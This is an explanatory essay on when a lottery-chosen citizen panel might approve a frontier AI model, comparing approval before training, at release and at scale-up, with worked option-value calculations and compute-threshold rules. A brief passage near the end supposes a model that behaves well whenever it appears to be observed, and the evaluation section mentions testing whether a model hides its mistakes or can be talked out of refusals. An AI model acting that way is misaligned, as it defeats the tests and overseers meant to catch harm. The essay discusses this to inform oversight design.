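# When Should a Citizen Panel Approve Frontier AI? Training, Release and Wider Access Compared

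## The life of a frontier model and the proposals for citizen approval

Citizen approval of frontier AI would require a company to get permission from a panel of ordinary people before going ahead with a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A lottery would select the members of the citizen panel so that they resemble the population, and they would hear evidence, deliberate and decide. An approval point is a stage in a model's life at which the company needs permission to continue work or widen access. It could come before the company trains the model, before it releases the model, or before each later step that gives more people access to the model or gives the model more freedom.

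For now, companies make most of these decisions, and governments step in irregularly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes two American arrangements. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies fund and which will coordinate testing before release. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers police themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it, and the new authority has no such supervisor. The public has no part in either arrangement. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards even if these slow AI development, though we can infer little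 from it about whether people want overseers chosen by lottery.

### From planned run to wide use

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, plans an invented model, Heron. Heron begins as a budget. Managers decide how much computing to spend, reserve the chips and the electricity, and gather the text, code and images that the training will draw on. Engineers measure the size of the job in FLOP, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer. If Larkfield runs 200,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the total is

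$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Lawmakers care about this number because it is one of the few facts about Heron that anyone can state before it exists. A law can set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which legal duties or an approval requirement apply.

Then the training run starts. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and slightly adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, to improve the next prediction. The weights are random and useless at first, but by the end of the run they are the model, and they fit on a handful of disks. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run Heron and alter it without repeating the 100 days of computing.

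At this stage, Heron continues texts well but is a poor assistant. Shorter rounds of further training follow, and these also count as part of the training run. Larkfield's staff supply examples of good answers, reward the model for solving tasks whose answers a program can check, and steer its conduct toward a written set of values. Anthropic calls its document of this kind a constitution. These later rounds can considerably improve the model's skills as well as its conduct, so the FLOP count in the original plan does not determine what the finished model will be able to do.

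The next step is evaluation, which tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some evaluations happen earlier, during the training run, because engineers save copies of the weights along the way and can test those. Larkfield might check whether Heron can find a flaw in a bank's software, whether it conceals its mistakes when a task goes badly, and whether a determined user can talk it out of its refusals.

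Larkfield's staff may already be using Heron by then to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This is internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without release. It can go on for months without anyone outside the company using the model.

First release can take two forms. With hosted access, customers send requests to Larkfield's servers, which run Heron and return the answers. Larkfield keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, close an account, withdraw a feature or switch off the whole service. With an open-weight release, Larkfield publishes the weights. Researchers can then study Heron directly, and small firms can build on it without depending on Larkfield. But anyone can also train the safeguards out of it and share the result, and Larkfield cannot recall copies of the weights.

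Scale-up, the stage after release, covers any widening of access: more users, new tools, more autonomy or fewer safeguards. Heron might go from a thousand paying companies to everyone with a phone. It might gain a web browser, then an email account, then permission to work overnight without checking in. Each of these changes can look like an ordinary product decision.

The three approval points sit on this path as follows.

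1. Before the training run. The panel judges a plan. If it refuses, Heron's weights never come into existence.
2. Before first release. The panel judges a finished model and its test results. If it refuses, outsiders get no access, but the weights exist and Larkfield's staff may carry on using them unless the refusal covers internal use too.
3. Before each scale-up. The panel judges a model with a record of real use. If it refuses, access stays as it is.

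Any approval rule has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, because companies return to training after release. Larkfield may, for example, train Heron's weights for another month and ship the result as Heron 1.1. The third approval point, wider access, exists only while access is hosted. Once Larkfield publishes the weights, other people decide who uses Heron and with what tools, and a panel can no longer withhold access.

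### Making a panel by lottery

Selection by lottery, which political scientists call sortition, usually takes two draws. Organisers first invite a large random sample of people, most of whom ignore the invitation. They then hold a second lottery among the volunteers to fill the seats, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education.

Taiwan has used a citizen assembly to address an AI problem. In 2024 scammers were using deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, in fraudulent advertisements. Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, recounts that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about it, and chose 447 people who statistically matched the wider population. They deliberated in groups of ten, with software as the facilitator, and a participant had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further.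 *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan* reports that 85% of the assembly agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and that a law followed with support from several parties.

That is about one seat for every 450 messages. The second draw can correct for age or region, but not for the fact that everyone on the panel chose to answer. People with no interest in the subject or no free time are probably less common on such a panel than in the country.

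A panel needs a briefing and facilitators, who keep the loudest members from taking over. The most detailed rules for both come from AIRA, a design for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority that draws on lectures the political theorist Hélène Landemore gave at Yale in 2023. Under AIRA, facilitators are chosen by lottery from a pool of screened professionals, and a simple majority of panel members can replace them. Companies, universities and research institutions nominate experts, who explain their fields and join the discussion but cannot vote. Letting companies nominate experts looks like a weakness, because Larkfield could help decide who explains Heron to the voters even though it has no vote itself, and the developer of a frontier model already holds most of the evidence about it.

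Advocates disagree about whether panels can work quickly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of AI oversight by citizens chosen by lot, argues that panels can reconvene fast enough to keep pace with technological change. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* page describes deliberation as a way to slow things down just enough for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. The second view seems more realistic for a panel that must absorb a technical file before voting.

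### Advice and veto

Most citizen panels only advise. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites nearly 600 panels chosen by lot, documented over twenty years by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its best examples include the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to constitutional change. The assemblies made recommendations, and voters decided in referendums. In Taiwan, the legislature passed the law.

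Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power a body like this holds. It runs from level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to level 5. The steps are easiest to follow with Larkfield as the authority that gives power away:

- At level 1 the panel informs Larkfield, which interprets the advice as it likes.
- At level 2 the panel produces a complete decision, and Larkfield must carry it out unless it uses a procedure, fixed beforehand, to amend or veto it.
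- At level 3 the decision binds, provided that it is legally and technically feasible and within the panel's remit.
- At level 4 Larkfield has also committed in advance to convene a binding panel whenever a stated condition occurs.
- At level 5 the panels and related bodies control the rules about when and how panels meet.

An approval point needs level 4 because the panel must be convened automatically. At level 3 the panel's decision is final, but the company chooses when to convene it and can decline to do so for the model that worries people. The company can veto the panel at level 2, while an approval point gives the veto to the panel. This veto is strong but narrow, since a panel with no other power can stop Heron but cannot rewrite it.

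Ovadya and colleagues argue that a higher level can be worse. If the members are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process, more power binds everyone to a bad decision. They also allow one company to be at different levels for different questions. In their example, the release of a new model is at level 2 and the document that governs the model's behaviour is at level 4.

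### Who has proposed what

Proposals for public power over AI differ in how much power they would give the public and in what that power would apply to. Hardly any of them concern approving or rejecting a particular model.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, sets the earliest point of control. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This makes public consent a condition for development, before any training run. But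 the statement has no procedure for establishing consent, which might come from a referendum, an act of a legislature or a run of opinion polls. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The statement does not propose a citizen panel, but a panel could also establish consent, and arguably better than a poll, because its members would have heard the case on each side before answering.

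Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They published the essay in September 2026, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. They argue that agreement among chief executives does not stop a race, because the companies, like Washington and Beijing, each fear that a rival will press on. They compare the situation to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters who all hold their positions catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that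 assurance requires verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which partly provides that verification. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators engaged by the companies, judging against limits the companies set, cannot reassure a rival government.

The argument depends on the stag-hunt reading being right. If some company or state would prefer the lead to a shared slowdown, even when it trusts everyone else to hold back, a credible witness can only report the defection. Deterring defection would also take some power to penalise it. A limit on pace applies to the whole frontier, and the natural place to enforce it is the training run, because training advances the frontier.

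Landemore's other proposals are less closely tied to any one model. In 2023 she, Sorota and Tang imagined a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, that would settle the boundaries of AI and a bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote specific policies. In August 2026, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wrote that there might not be time for that and suggested starting with something faster. AI chatbots would consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Participants would correct the draft through online deliberation, and citizens' assemblies would later ratify or replace it. The document would have the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments still face some consequences for ignoring but no court enforces, so Larkfield could train and release Heron in breach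 of the constitution.

AIRA is more elaborate. Its assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries, with a fresh group for each two-week session. They would pass rules for AI companies by a two-thirds vote. A committee of 25, confirmed by the assembly rather than drawn by lot, would check compliance and issue sanctions, and disputes would go to international arbitration. AIRA's designers justify the assembly's size on the grounds that about 1,067 people suffice to represent the world within a 3% margin of error. That is true of a simple random sample of humanity, but the assembly would not be one, because India would get the same six seats as Iceland to keep the largest countries from dominating. A bigger limitation is that the rules would bind only companies that agree to submit. AIRA's designers expect companies to join because customers will trust those that do, which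 may be optimistic about customers. The assembly would write general rules, and Heron would come before the committee only if Larkfield seemed to have broken one.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more modest plan, which is probably the easiest to start. A council of 100 Americans, serving two-year terms after a three-month briefing, would select three model constitutions. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the submissions without choosing among them. Some federal contracts would require a model trained on one of the three constitutions. Companies could ignore the council if they were willing to forgo those contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and expects private buyers to come to prefer the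 same standard. For Heron, the council's choice would take effect during further training. It would shape how the model behaves but would not settle whether Larkfield should build or release it.

In Britain, the campaign group Pull The Plug wants the government to fund "binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI" and implement their decisions. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion founded the group in late 2025. It helped organise a march past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026, which PauseAI (2026), a partner in the event, put at more than 300 people. The marchers' coalition called for both citizens' assemblies and a global pause in frontier research, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reported.

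The demand is clear about how much force an assembly's decisions should have, but vague about what they would cover. Transformer describes assemblies that would decide how AI should be developed, while the campaign's own page focuses on how people want AI to be used in their lives. The difference matters a great deal for a British assembly, because the campaign's targets are mostly American companies and a British government has little control over a training run in Texas. It could more plausibly control whether the finished model goes on sale in Britain, in which case the assembly would make its decision at first release or scale-up. The general idea has some lay support. A British people's panel on AI, whose recommendations appear in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, asked for a system of governance with citizens at the heart of decision-making.

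The prohibition and the limit on pace apply before a model exists, Frazier's council acts during training, and the other designs mostly set general rules. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that assemblies set limits for officials beforehand and review their conduct afterwards. None of these proposals details a panel that approves or rejects a specific model at release, or each time access to it widens.

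### Whether any lay body has held this power

No lay body appears to have held binding power to approve or refuse a frontier model. This could be wrong, because it rests on the lack of any cited precedent, but writers who had every reason to cite one have not done so. Ovadya and colleagues list experiments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and mention citizen power over a release only as something a company might do. Landemore reviews much the same record in an appeal that names the heads of three of those companies.

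The companies' own efforts were smaller. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a research model on them, which was less biased in some areas than the standard one. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise in training a model that it deployed. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public input; Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it achieved far less than the company's reach allowed. Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a few outside experts.

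Before it became Meta, Facebook put some of its platform policies to a user vote, but Frazier recounts that the effort failed because of low turnout. A panel chosen by lottery avoids this problem because it needs only a few hundred participants, rather than the millions needed for a vote of all users.

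## Why early decisions are easier to make and harder to inform

If a panel rules on Heron before training, it has complete control over the model but almost no evidence about it. After a year of public use, the panel has plenty of evidence, but companies, schools and other software already depend on the model. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

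Avoiding the harm requires people to know about it and be able to change the technology, ideally at the same time. As a technology is used more, people learn more about its effects but find it harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this loss of control to people and institutions adjusting to a technology until whole groups have an interest in keeping it. For Heron, these would be the customers who reorganised their offices around it and the investors who paid for the chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same idea to frontier AI, arguing that oversight is only real if information arrives while intervention can still change the course of events.

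Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. He wanted governance that adapts to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. His description also fits frontier models imperfectly, because control over them falls in steps, first when the weights are created and again if the developer publishes them. Under hosted access, control can last long after public use begins.

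### Option value

Economists had worked out part of this a few years earlier. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, when the planner will know more later. Option value is what planners gain by keeping the choice open until they know more.

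Suppose a dam will turn out to be worth either +100 or −60 to a valley, with equal odds, and the planner will learn which next year. Building now is worth 20 on average. Waiting is worth 50 on average, because the planner will then build only in the good case, so the option value is 30. But if building now would also earn 40 in the first year, it is worth 60, which is more than waiting, and the planner should build. Acting early gives up the option value, but other gains can outweigh that loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise.

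Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact, $B(1,\theta)$ the later benefit of having acted and $B(0,\theta)$ the later benefit of not having acted. Then

$$\text{option value} = E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the average result when the planner chooses after learning $\theta$, and the second is the best average result when the planner must choose before learning it. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns $\theta$ can always ignore it. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the decision. An approval point therefore has option value only if the panel will later receive evidence that could change its decision and will still be able to act on it.

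Whether to wait depends a lot on where the evidence comes from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent if the information arrives without the risky act, and dependent if only the act produces it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Independent learning strengthens the case for waiting. When learning is dependent, there is a stronger case for doing a little, and how little depends on how much a small step reveals. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields information, as in his example of releasing genetically modified organisms.

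If the panel refuses Heron's training run, researchers can still study older models and improve their tests, but nobody will find out what Heron itself can do. Once Heron exists, Larkfield can test it without releasing it, but to find out how millions of people will use it, Larkfield has to give some of them access.

Refusing or delaying a run can still make sense as a way to let safety research catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice. Safety knowledge $S$ grows through research and loses value as capability $F$ advances:

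$$\dot{S} = \sigma(F)\,y(s) - d\,\dot{F}\,S.$$

Here $\sigma(F)$ is how productive safety research is with models of capability $F$, $y(s)$ is the yield from devoting a share $s$ of effort to safety, and $d$ is how quickly progress makes old knowledge obsolete. If research productivity is constant and old knowledge carries over in full, pausing to learn first is best. Waiting to do the research with stronger models can be better only if those models make it more productive and earlier knowledge would have become less useful by then. Even then, society has less protection in the meantime. Both conditions seem plausible for AI, so pausing now to study is a reasonable position, but uncertainty alone is not enough to justify it.

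### Economic models of unknown harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, a disaster is coming with probability $\mu$, at an unknown date. If it strikes, some of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. Each quiet year makes the planner less worried:

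$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. In their illustration $\mu$ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, $\mu$ has fallen to about 8%.

They prove that gradual adoption is best and that, under fairly weak conditions, it should start slowly and speed up only when the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the illustration, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because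 a short delay loses little compared with the growth still to come. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast. Some rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date is always better than leaving those companies unregulated.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable for AI. The model also assumes a risk-neutral planner and a technology that improves at a fixed rate however many sectors adopt it, so the result applies to release and scale-up, not to whether to train an AI model. The most important assumption is probably that the planner learns as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology.

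Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption and gets different answers. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning", and argues that some harms appear only in real use. A new social media algorithm may look innocuous in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone has it. In his model, there are two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of full adoption reached by then. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once whenever

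$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0,$$

and otherwise not at all. Here $b$ is the benefit per period, $d$ the damage if the technology is harmful, and $\delta$ the weight on the second period. The first two terms can add up to a loss, which society accepts as the price of finding out. If society cannot reverse adoption, an optimistic planner should slow down in order to learn, while a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little.

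How much a panel can learn before release depends on the harm. Testers can check beforehand how good a model is at breaking into computers, but they can learn much less in a laboratory about how it will affect schooling or people's trust in the news. A panel worried mainly about hacking therefore has a strong case for waiting for tests, whereas one worried about schooling or trust in the news may learn little until some people use the model.

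The planners in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's know as much as anyone else, but in practice Larkfield will know more about Heron than any regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study irreversible development by a developer that learns privately as it goes. Given the same information, the developer would always want to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator has no idea what the developer will learn or how fast, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

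Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee for taking part, combined with a hard quota on development, achieves this. Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra to go further, so it stops early only if it has received bad enough news, in which case the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota protects against a developer that becomes slightly more confident every month without a disaster and carries on after a more cautious regulator with the same information would have stopped. With no regulation, or with a tax proportional to development, the worst-case loss can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest training FLOP as one measure of development, which would make the quota a compute threshold that nobody may cross. If the regulator is also learning, the quota should move as the regulator's beliefs change.

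*Technology Speed Limits*, a later paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), allows for learning both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The regulator limits how far the technology may scale in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns. The proof covers companies that gain more than society from success or lose less from failure. If there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive limit is also the only time-consistent rule with that guarantee, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway. Time consistency matters for a citizen panel because its members change and one panel may be unable to bind the next.

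These theorems assume that the regulator can enforce the limit and can put a value on the benefits and harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set limits, and who should set them, to democratic deliberation. They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since scaling continued without significant harm and taught people a lot. Hindsight is a weak test here, though, because a society that takes a 10% risk of disaster will avoid disaster nine times out of ten.

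Adding a later review does not always help. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become clearer only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare advance approval with later withdrawal and with liability for damage, and conclude that advance approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. That advice seems risky for an open-weight release, which no regulator can withdraw.

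### A worked comparison of the three points

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the three approval points depend on one another. Suppose Heron is harmful with probability 0.1. A safe Heron brings a benefit of 100, and a harmful one causes a loss of 2,000 if Larkfield releases it fully. Training costs 20. A harmful Heron also does 100 of damage before release, perhaps because someone steals the weights or a test goes wrong. If the panel refuses training, the value is 0.

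If Larkfield trains Heron and releases it with no later check, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 2{,}000 - 20 - 0.1 \times 100 = -140.$$

A panel that gets only one decision, before training, should therefore refuse, even though Heron is probably safe.

Now add a release test that catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and a panel that follows the result. The chance that a safe Heron reaches the public is 0.81, and the chance that a harmful one does is 0.02:

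$$0.81 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 2{,}000 - 20 - 10 = +11.$$

Training is now worthwhile because the panel can refuse release later. The test is still crude. It stops 17% of models, and slightly more than half of those are safe.

Next, suppose Larkfield opens only 5% of access at first. Field evidence from these users catches 90% of the harmful models that got past the test and raises no false alarms, but the delay costs 10% of the later benefit. A safe Heron yields 5 from the early users and $0.9 \times 95 = 85.5$ from everyone else, or 90.5 in total. A harmful Heron costs 100 during the trial, and another 1,900 in the one case in ten that the field evidence misses, which averages 290. The value is

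$$0.81 \times 90.5 - 0.02 \times 290 - 20 - 10 \approx +37.5.$$

Along this path, the chance that Heron is harmful falls from 10% before training to 2.4% after it passes the test, and to about 0.25% after a trial with no alarm. The panel that approves training has the least information of the three, and its approval makes sense only because later panels will know more.

The result is sensitive to harm before release. If that harm is 500 instead of 100, every plan that includes training loses another 40.

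| Plan | Value if harm before release is 100 | Value if harm before release is 500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse to train | 0 | 0 |
| Train and release with no check | −140 | −180 |
| Train, test, then release fully | +11 | −29 |
| Train, test, open 5%, then widen | about +37.5 | about −2.5 |

In the right-hand column, refusing to train is best, even if a decent test and a cautious trial would follow. Training stops being worthwhile when harm before release exceeds about 210 with the test alone, or about 475 with the test and the trial. A panel that first sees Heron at release cannot correct the mistake of training it. The panel should still approve a Heron that passes the test, because refusing would not undo any harm done before release.

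The gain from staging also depends on being able to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes the general point that a staged decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to stop and the possible loss is bounded. Suppose Larkfield runs its trial by sending the weights to 5% of users, and they pass on copies. The field evidence still arrives, but nobody can use it, and a harmful Heron costs the full 2,000:

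$$0.81 \times 90.5 - 0.02 \times 2{,}000 - 20 - 10 \approx +3.3.$$

This is worse than the +11 from releasing Heron fully after the test, because the trial adds a delay without preventing any harm. The panel needs someone who can stop access from expanding from 5% to 100%. It does not need to reverse the harm done during the trial, because the calculation already includes that harm.

### Rivals, sunk costs and shared blind spots

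The calculation leaves out rivals. Refusing to train is worth 0 only if nobody else builds a similar model. If harm before release is 500, approving the staged plan loses 2.5. But if refusal would cause an unchecked rival to release a similar model in Heron's place, society would lose 180, so even a 2% chance of this would make approval the better choice. This argument works only if approving Heron would keep the rival's model off the market, and companies have an obvious interest in exaggerating the chance that it would. If the rival will release its model anyway, approving Heron may add a second risk.

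It also assumes that the panel will refuse when a model fails the test. By the time of release, Larkfield has spent the 20, its staff may depend on Heron, and customers may be waiting. The money is gone whatever the panel decides, so it should not affect the decision, but people often find this hard to accept. If pressure leads the panel to approve half of the models that fail the test, the value of the plan with testing and full release falls from +11 to −64.5. In that case, it would have been better to refuse at the start, when fewer people had something to lose. This is a serious argument for an early approval point, even though the evidence is worse at that stage.

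Finally, the test and the trial may miss the same harmful models. The calculation assumes that field evidence catches 90% of the harmful models that the test missed, but the harm from those models is the hardest to see. A model might behave well whenever it appears to be under observation, or do damage only when very large numbers of people rely on it. Staged release is better than full release after the test only if the trial catches more than about 20% of the remaining harmful models. If Gans is right that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of adoption, a 5% trial catches only 5% of those models and the staged plan is worth only about +5. The best trial would then open about 60% of access, which is hardly a cautious first step, and would be worth about +17.

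## Approving a training run

If a panel has to approve training runs before they start, the trigger for approval must be something Larkfield knows in advance and an outsider can check. Most laws on frontier AI use the amount of training compute as the trigger, and a panel would probably have to do the same.

### Estimating the size of a run

Larkfield's chip booking gave 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Heron. Engineers can also estimate training compute from the model's design. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the program performs about six operations per parameter (a parameter is, roughly, one of the weights): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. So

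$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens.}$$

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

This is above the 10²⁵ threshold in EU law and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. Heron is far above both thresholds.

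*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's research centre, suggests comparing the two estimates to verify what a company declares. If Larkfield declares 5 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches its chip booking. If it declares only 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁶, and an inspector should ask what the other two-thirds of the computing is for. The inspector also has to know the model's design, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

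### What the existing lines require

A company doesn't need permission to cross either threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can change the threshold as technology changes. Under the procedure on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer before training.

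According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first stage of a training run. But they apply only to companies that put a model on the EU market.

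California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Larkfield could do all this and train Heron without anyone's approval.

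The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, comes closer to a power over training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development for 45 days, and then for longer, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's lets a run go ahead unless an official finds a danger, while an approval point holds it back until the panel agrees. Showing that a danger is imminent would be very hard before training starts, so the default probably decides most cases.

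### The application

An approval point needs a trigger based on intention, because a panel that hears about a run after it has crossed the computing threshold is too late to approve it in advance. Existing laws have usable wording. California's law covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing, and the EU's notice period can start when a company learns that it will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains the EU's reasoning that large runs take a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing in advance. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a company commits resources to pre-training.

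Even that may be a little late for approval. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 200,000 idle chips cost $9.6 million a day, and a six-week panel would cost Larkfield about $400 million. Larkfield would find the chips other work, so the real cost would be lower, but every day of delay would still put pressure on the panel. Larkfield would do better to apply while it is still negotiating for the chips.

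The application could cover the following.

| Part | What Larkfield could state | How well an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Parameters, tokens, chips, dates and total FLOP | Well, from the design and the chip booking |
| Data | Sources, filters, and any text that other models wrote | Partly, by sampling |
| Security | Who can reach the weights and how staff guard them | Fairly well, by inspecting sites and systems that already exist |
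| Purpose | Hosted service, open-weight release, internal research, or a base for later models | Poorly, because plans change |
| Forecast | Expected scores on named tests, with margins of error | Only after training |

Much of the application would not be new work, because the EU already requires companies to document a model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use. The application could also include a stopping plan that lists the test results at which Larkfield would halt the run and report back.

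The forecast is the most important part for the panel and the hardest to check. Without it, the panel would know that Heron will be large and well guarded, but not what it will be able to do.

### How well scale predicts ability

Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, because it falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the skill appeared abruptly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that counts a nearly correct sum as wrong. They may be right, but exact answers still matter to a panel worried about cyberattacks, because it needs to know whether an attack would work.

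*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from runs with about a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark it used, forecasts were useful if they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable if they included only smaller models. For Heron, a hundredth is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a trial model large enough for a useful forecast would be above the EU line.

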